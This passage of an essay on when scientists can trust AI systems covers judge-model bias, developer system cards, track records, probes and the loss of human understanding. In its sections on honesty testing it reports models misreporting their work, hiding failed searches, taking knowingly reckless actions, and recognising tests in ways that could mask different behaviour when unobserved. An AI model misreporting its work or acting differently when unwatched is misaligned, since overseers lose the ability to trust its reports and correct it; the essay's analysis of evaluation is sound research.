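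Kim and colleagues studied the use of one model, the judge, to grade another by treating the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 850 of 1,000 questions and a weaker model on 700, all of them among the judge's 850. Both are wrong on the other 150. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of these, the judge marks 90 mistakes as correct and gives the weaker model 79 per cent instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of less accurate models in this way, especially those from the judge's own company. A judge also underrates a more accurate model, because it marks correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

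An appraiser can also be accurate about something other than what the novice wants to know. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee 2026) discusses models that predict from a psychology paper's text and statistics whether its findings will replicate. They were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time. In their training data, a study counted as replicated if the team that repeated it said so, which mostly meant that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By that measure, 39 per cent of the original studies passed. When researchers instead pooled the old and new data and checked whether the combined evidence supported the effect, 68 per cent passed.

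A reader deciding whether to believe a finding probably cares more about the combined evidence. But once a tool has a reputation for predicting "replicability", people can easily use its score to judge how far to believe a paper. Lee calls this "inference by false ascent", in which people describe a narrow measure in broader terms and then use it for purposes it does not fit.

### What the developer stands to gain

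To show how interests can affect research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose the companies and the non-profits examined equally good drugs, and the non-profits' reports were always right. Then 62 per cent of the drugs deserved a favourable report, but 95 per cent of the companies' reports were favourable. At least 33 of every 95 favourable company reports were therefore mistaken, and reading one should raise a doctor's confidence in a drug from 62 per cent to at most 65 per cent. Company reports may be more reliable than this, since companies may only fund studies of drugs they expect to do well.

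Much of the public evidence about leading AI models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their own models. The company that sells the model chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results. The results may still be accurate, but a reader should ask how likely the company would have been to publish worse ones.

A company's statements about its own model deserve more weight when they hurt the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after recent incidents. Candour can also help a company's reputation, but it is hard to see why either company would invent a weakness.

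### What a perfect record supports

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't tell whether the expert's answers are right can't count how many were, but Goldman argues that some claims he can't check now will become easy to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to look up and see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must have some special way of knowing them, even if the novice has no idea what it is.

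A person can test an AI system by asking it 300 questions in an afternoon, provided somebody knows the answers, but a juror has no chance to test an expert witness this way.

If the machine gets all 300 questions right, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on such questions is no higher than about 1 per cent. A machine with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting them all right (0.99³⁰⁰). A quick way to find this limit on the error rate is to divide 3 by the number of questions.

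An error rate of 1 per cent may be fine for single questions, but research results often depend on many steps. If a result depends on 100 steps all being right, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the result will be right only 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require an error rate of about 0.05 per cent per step, and a tester would need to see the machine answer nearly 6,000 questions without a mistake to establish that rate.

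The system's real error rate may be well below 1 per cent, and it may catch some of its own mistakes. So 37 per cent is roughly the worst case consistent with the record, not a forecast. Testing complete results would avoid the assumption that errors are independent, but complete results take much longer to check, and even 20 perfect ones would be consistent with a failure rate of 14 per cent.

A track record also belongs to a particular version of a model. Goldman suggests that people trained by a proven expert are probably good too. An exact copy of a proven model is more likely to be reliable than any trainee, because it has all the original's abilities. The next version's reliability is less certain. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in coding tests designed to elicit misreporting. Although this change was an improvement,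 it shows that one version's record can be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

People most need to judge a machine's reliability on questions they have no way to check. The usual argument goes like this:

1. The system has been right on nearly all the questions that people could check.
2. The questions they cannot check are similar in everything that affects its accuracy.
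3. So it is probably right on nearly all of those too.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. One reason to doubt it is that the questions people cannot check tend to be harder. Suppose a system makes 7 mistakes on 700 easy questions, 6 on 200 harder ones and 9 on the 100 hardest. Its error rate is 2.2 per cent overall, but rises from 1 per cent on the easy questions to 9 per cent on the hardest. For a question harder than any of these, 9 per cent is a better initial estimate than 2.2 per cent, though probably still too low.

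The two kinds of question may also differ because training on human approval can reward true answers where graders can check them and merely convincing ones where they can't.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a partial remedy. An evaluator could ask a system to predict the results of unfinished experiments and seal its answers until the results are in. If the system does as well on these as on questions whose answers people already knew, its accuracy does not depend on remembering the answers or on somebody being able to check them at the time. But the test is slow. A prediction about a drug's effects over twenty years takes twenty years to check, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times.

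Premise 2 would also fail if a system could detect when people were checking its work and behaved differently when they were not. No number of correct answers on tests could rule this out, so a system's honesty matters as well as its accuracy.

### Honesty under test

Hardwig required an expert to be honest as well as competent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), sets out a similar standard for AI agents. It starts from Hardwig's point that nobody can master every subject, and proposes that people should trust agents that are demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test and refute, and behave in "epistemically virtuous" ways.

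For a scientist, the most important question is whether a system truthfully reports what it did. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a task that requires a web search when the search tool isn't working, and counting how often the model's final message fails to mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of the company's earlier models to leave flaws in its own code unreported. A model that claims to have run a search it never ran is like a scientist who invents a measurement, so these improvements are directly relevant to Hardwig's condition.

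But recent models often detect that they are being tested. Anthropic calls the rates of this awareness significant in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, and says that the model does not always put it into words. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more often than earlier models had.

Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model is truthful if the model can recognise the tests and behave differently in them. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model always reports its work truthfully or that it makes a false report in one task out of ten. She runs 50 tests and finds no false reports. A model that lied in one task out of ten would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing them all, so she can be more than 99 per cent confident that this one is truthful. But if a dishonest model would recognise nine tests out of ten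 and report truthfully in those, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of passing all 50, and her confidence should be only 62 per cent.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, just as an honest accountant keeps the same books whether or not she expects an audit. Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, given the model's awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news site Transformer. Bad conduct is still informative. If a model misreports its work even when it probably knows that someone is checking, there is little reason to expect better when nobody is.

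A machine is less likely to mistake ordinary work for a test. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The company cautions that its staff's tasks may differ from those of outside users. A laboratory could do something similar by secretly repeating a random sample of the analyses it had given to a machine.

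### Looking inside, and asking outsiders

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity instead of its answers. If it worked well enough, a researcher could tell whether a system internally treated a claim as false while asserting it, even if she didn't understand the claim. Anthropic says its analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicate that the model sometimes took reckless actions while aware that they were transgressive. Hardwig thought people needed roughly this kind of evidence about one another's character.

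Such methods would reveal insincerity, but a sincere model can still be mistaken. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much a model's internal activity adds to its answers. They trained simple programs, called probes, to read from that activity whether the model treats a claim as true. Two models both accepted a given false claim 13 per cent of the time judging by their answers, and 9 per cent judging by the probes. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated between models as those in the answers.

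Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two models accepted. Given one shared error and one true claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on the kinds of question it was trained on, and about 65 per cent of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People must train and test such a detector on questions with known answers, so it has the same problem as a track record. The study used only models that anyone can download, many of them much smaller than the leading systems, so results for the leading systems may differ.

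Outside evaluators address a different weakness, the developer's interest in good results. Anthropic's September card reports that METR's test results agreed with the company's own view of how much its models were speeding up AI research. That agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's staff would get by repeating the company's tests, if METR could have reached and published the opposite conclusion. Evaluators are also people whom others can question and blame, as Ortmann's account requires. But they cannot stop a model from recognising a test, and they usually need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

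Evaluators would be well placed to run the slow tests that developers have little commercial reason to run. They could collect sealed predictions from each new model, check them as the experiments finished, and publish the mistakes even after the developer had stopped selling the model.

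## What a scientific community loses when none of its members understands

Suppose evaluators had run every test they could think of, and people had excellent grounds for believing a machine's answers. On many accounts of knowledge, they would then know that those answers were true. Heidari and Mohseni begin with a similar case, an oracle that correctly answers every question, whether about a vaccine for a new virus or the proof of an old conjecture, but never explains its answers. They think people should use the answers. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, or carry on the research if the oracle disappeared.

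Since the oracle is always right, whatever is missing cannot be reliability. Heidari and Mohseni think it is understanding.

### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

When he was about 11, Tim Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he wrote down the differences between successive cubes and then the differences between those differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and then 6 and 6. He found by experiment that repeating this with nth powers always leads to the constant n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

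Anyone who has read this knows that the third differences of the cubes are all 6, because people can pass on this kind of knowledge by stating it. But most readers would have to write out a new table to find the third differences of 2n³ + n. Someone who understands the pattern can say at once that they are all 12, because each round of differences lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old exponent. The leading term goes from 2n³ to 6n², then 12n, then 12, and the extra n drops out.

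Heidari and Mohseni draw on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view that people can get knowledge from testimony, but understanding is an achievement that requires grasping the matter themselves. The explanation just given was also testimony, and it may have helped. But a reader who merely takes it on trust that each round lowers the power has learned one more fact and still cannot answer a question about a new formula. Gowers himself had only the pattern at first, but his hours of playing with numbers helped him understand the theory much better when his teachers later covered it.

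### Two ways to measure progress

Philosophers disagree about whether results that nobody understands count as scientific progress. In Heidari and Mohseni's summary, Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, while Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world.

Suppose the oracle settles 1,000 open questions in a year and explains none of the answers. Bird can count this as a great deal of progress, but Dellsén can't count it as progress until people can do more with the answers than repeat them. Now suppose someone finds a half-page proof of a theorem that previously took 300 pages to prove. Everyone already knew the theorem was true, but most mathematicians would call the new proof progress, which favours Dellsén. Bird could reply that people have learned why the theorem holds, and that this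 is knowledge too. But then he should agree that the oracle's answers leave out something valuable.

AlphaFold is an awkward case for Dellsén, because his definition of understanding includes prediction as well as explanation. Biologists can predict far more protein structures than before, but only because the model does it for them, and they would lose most of that ability without it.

Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén and call an unexplained result "potential" progress. But their argument requires only the claim that understanding is one of science's essential aims, which is weaker than his definition of progress.

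### What mathematicians want from a proof

Mathematicians faced the same question in September 2026, when 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories accept that language models can solve major problems, but they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

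The proxy used to work because solving a famous problem nearly always took new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, it reached a textbook that students could follow. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can study them, much of this work never happens. The signatories fear the loss of a "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. They also point out that supervisors often set problems mainly to develop students' skills, and that a machine's answer does not develop them.

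William Thurston expressed this idea before the dispute, writing in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). But not every mathematician puts understanding first. Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because he did not want to suggest that it is wrong to treat understanding as a means to solving problems, as he does. He thinks mathematicians range from those with this attitude to those who solve problems in order to understand.

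In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind objects that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, for instance when computers began to assist with proofs. He adds that it may take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work. This is a fair objection to expecting one person to grasp a whole proof, but a group of mathematicians must still do the interpreting.

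### Three abilities, spread across a community

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three parts:

- **Comprehension:** people can explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits.
- **Critical assessment:** people can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
- **Capability retention:** the community can keep doing this kind of work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

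Suppose an AI system discovers an antibiotic and explains how the drug kills bacteria. Biologists comprehend the mechanism if they can explain it in their own words. They can assess the explanation critically if, when a resistant strain appears, they can work out whether the explanation was wrong. Chemists have retained their capability if they can still develop the next antibiotic after the company withdraws the system. Heidari and Mohseni think people will often still be able to comprehend AI results, and that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to erode the other two abilities.

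No single person needs all three. The community can divide them among its members, as long as it also passes them on to new researchers. But Heidari and Mohseni agree with the philosopher Kenneth Boyd that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. For example, villagers whose machines manage a river do not understand the river if none of them can read the machines' reports.

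This is why Heidari and Mohseni distinguish relying on the oracle from relying on a cardiologist, whose understanding remains in the community. Hardwig's conclusion still holds, since it can be rational to believe the oracle. But they argue that a community whose members held only beliefs taken from the oracle would have failed at another of science's purposes.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why this matters. First, understanding is valuable in itself. Second, it helps people notice and repair failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. Third, people cannot properly govern what they do not understand, because they cannot contest or correct it. Although the second reason may seem irrelevant to an oracle that is never wrong, users of a real system would have to find out whether it was still right in a new field. Heidari and Mohseni argue that users could not establish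 this by relying wholly on the system itself.

### Keeping track of what nobody understands

A verified finding, in Heidari and Mohseni's terms, is a claim whose correctness somebody has checked by methods the community accepts. An understood finding is one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. The Riemann hypothesis is now verified but not yet understood. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

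- **Labelling:** a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence:** an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding:** funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority:** this work starts with findings that would be costly if wrong, that many other results depend on, or that affect what people decide to pursue.

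Suppose a field has 1,000 findings and its members understand 900 of them. AI then adds 1,000 verified findings a year, of which people explain 150. After five years people understand 1,650 of the 6,000 findings, which is more than ever, but the share they understand has fallen from 90 per cent to less than 28 per cent. The number of other results that rest on the 4,350 unexplained findings matters more than this fall, which doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost anything. A field that followed the dependence rule could find out that number.

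Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that mathematicians give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Someone who spent two years making a proof of the Riemann hypothesis readable could then build a career on that work.

### Whether understanding is worth the cost

Scientists have lost understanding before. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole process, including the checks. This second difference matters more, because the understanding didn't always pass to someone else. Laboratories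 copied the short wire in the TEA laser without knowing why it mattered, and makers of measuring instruments only partly understand their own products.

A more serious objection is that insisting on understanding could cause deaths. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year and researchers held it back for two years to work out its mechanism, 2,000 people would die. Heidari and Mohseni do not ask for such a delay. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, and the same is still true of lithium. A drug that has passed its trials can go to patients, labelled as not yet explained.

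The harder case is when research would go faster without people trying to follow it. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on it democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. Democratic decisions are hard to make in an emergency, since a two-month debate during an epidemic could use up most of the time saved. Communities would probably have to agree in advance on which emergencies qualify. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that money spent explaining a treatment that already works could have funded the search for another.

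One could also ask why the understanding has to be human. If AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims, perhaps they are members of the community and their understanding counts towards the community's. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out such membership, but they answer that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it.

A critic could object that this just builds the word "human" into the aim. But suppose a town has to decide whether to build a dam, and only machines understand how it might fail. The townspeople can accept or refuse the machines' advice, but they cannot argue about it. That is a real loss even if the advice is good, though it may be a small one to someone who cares only that the town gets the right dam.

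### Whether machines can teach people what they find

If AI systems can explain their discoveries, the gap between verified and understood findings may close by itself. Some evidence suggests that people can learn a strategy from a machine and keep it after the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, paid 1,155 people to play a game in which they made ten moves through a network and gained or lost points on each. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because these led to links worth 400 points each. Only one of 600 people who played in groups without machines discovered it, while a learning program discovered it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

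Another 15 groups started with five people and three such programs. Four more generations, all human, then played in turn. Each person saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then played on new networks. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, but it had died out in the other six. In each generation, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the players in these groups described the strategy when asked to write down how they played. They had worked it out from the moves, because nobody passed on written explanations.

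This is good evidence that a discovery can outlast the machine that made it. But the strategy can be stated in one sentence, and the players could see from the scores whom to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a contrasting case, because its predictions have not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

Chess is a more demanding test. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself. The researchers identified concepts inside the program, chose puzzles that illustrated them, and asked four grandmasters for the best moves. They then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions and gave them new puzzles on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

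Each grandmaster attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these gains range from one to five more correct answers. All four saw the solutions, so the experiment can't separate what they learned from differences between the two sets of puzzles. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards missed AlphaZero's move on another puzzle about the same concept.

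*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI systems may use new kinds of mathematics that they can share with one another but not explain to people, and that trying to understand their discoveries would only slow progress. It responds that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise, test and correct, and that people need explanations to steer research towards discoveries that AI cannot yet make.

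*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a different worry, that people might come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them. This would be a problem if people could only repeat the explanations. But if the explanations enabled them to handle new cases on their own, as a good textbook does, they would understand the theory, and it would not matter much that an AI had explained it. Heidari and Mohseni likewise accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help.

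Whether people keep trying to understand mathematics may depend on what universities and journals reward. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that human understanding can deepen even as new mathematics depends on it less, but that it could stall if academic institutions do not adapt. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford says the goal should be to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

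### Whether people lose skills they hand over

Teaching only works if people still have the skills to follow the lesson. Some of the most direct evidence on whether people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, either before or after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before to 22.4 per cent after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this as a warning sign, not proof, because the study was not randomised and something other than AI may have changed.

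*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
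| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but once it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. For the more experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

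A small study points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging a theory. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Heidari and Mohseni cite, is closer to research. People who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without having saved significant time. This suggests that the greater danger is to skills people have not yet acquired. Heidari and Mohseni therefore recommend that new researchers do the skill-building parts of their work without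 AI until they are competent.

### Believing that one understands

The labelling rule depends on researchers knowing whether they understand a result. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI could make this harder by encouraging three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think that a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and developers. Messeri and Crockett feared a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less", and argued that more accurate models would not prevent it.

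They were writing about the much weaker systems of 2024, but some later findings fit their warning. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues that linked AI use to a narrower range of topics across science, though they note that more capable systems might correct this. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI critically. Neither result measures whether scientists overestimate their own understanding. The first is about which questions scientists study, and the doctors in the second may have followed the bad advice without thinking they understood the reasons for it.

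This kind of illusion is fairly easy to expose in one person. Heidari and Mohseni suggest checking whether researchers can defend their work without AI in the examinations, talks and replies to reviewers that universities and journals already use to test them. Someone who has only memorised a machine's explanation of difference sequences can recite it perfectly but will get stuck when an examiner asks about 2n³ + n.
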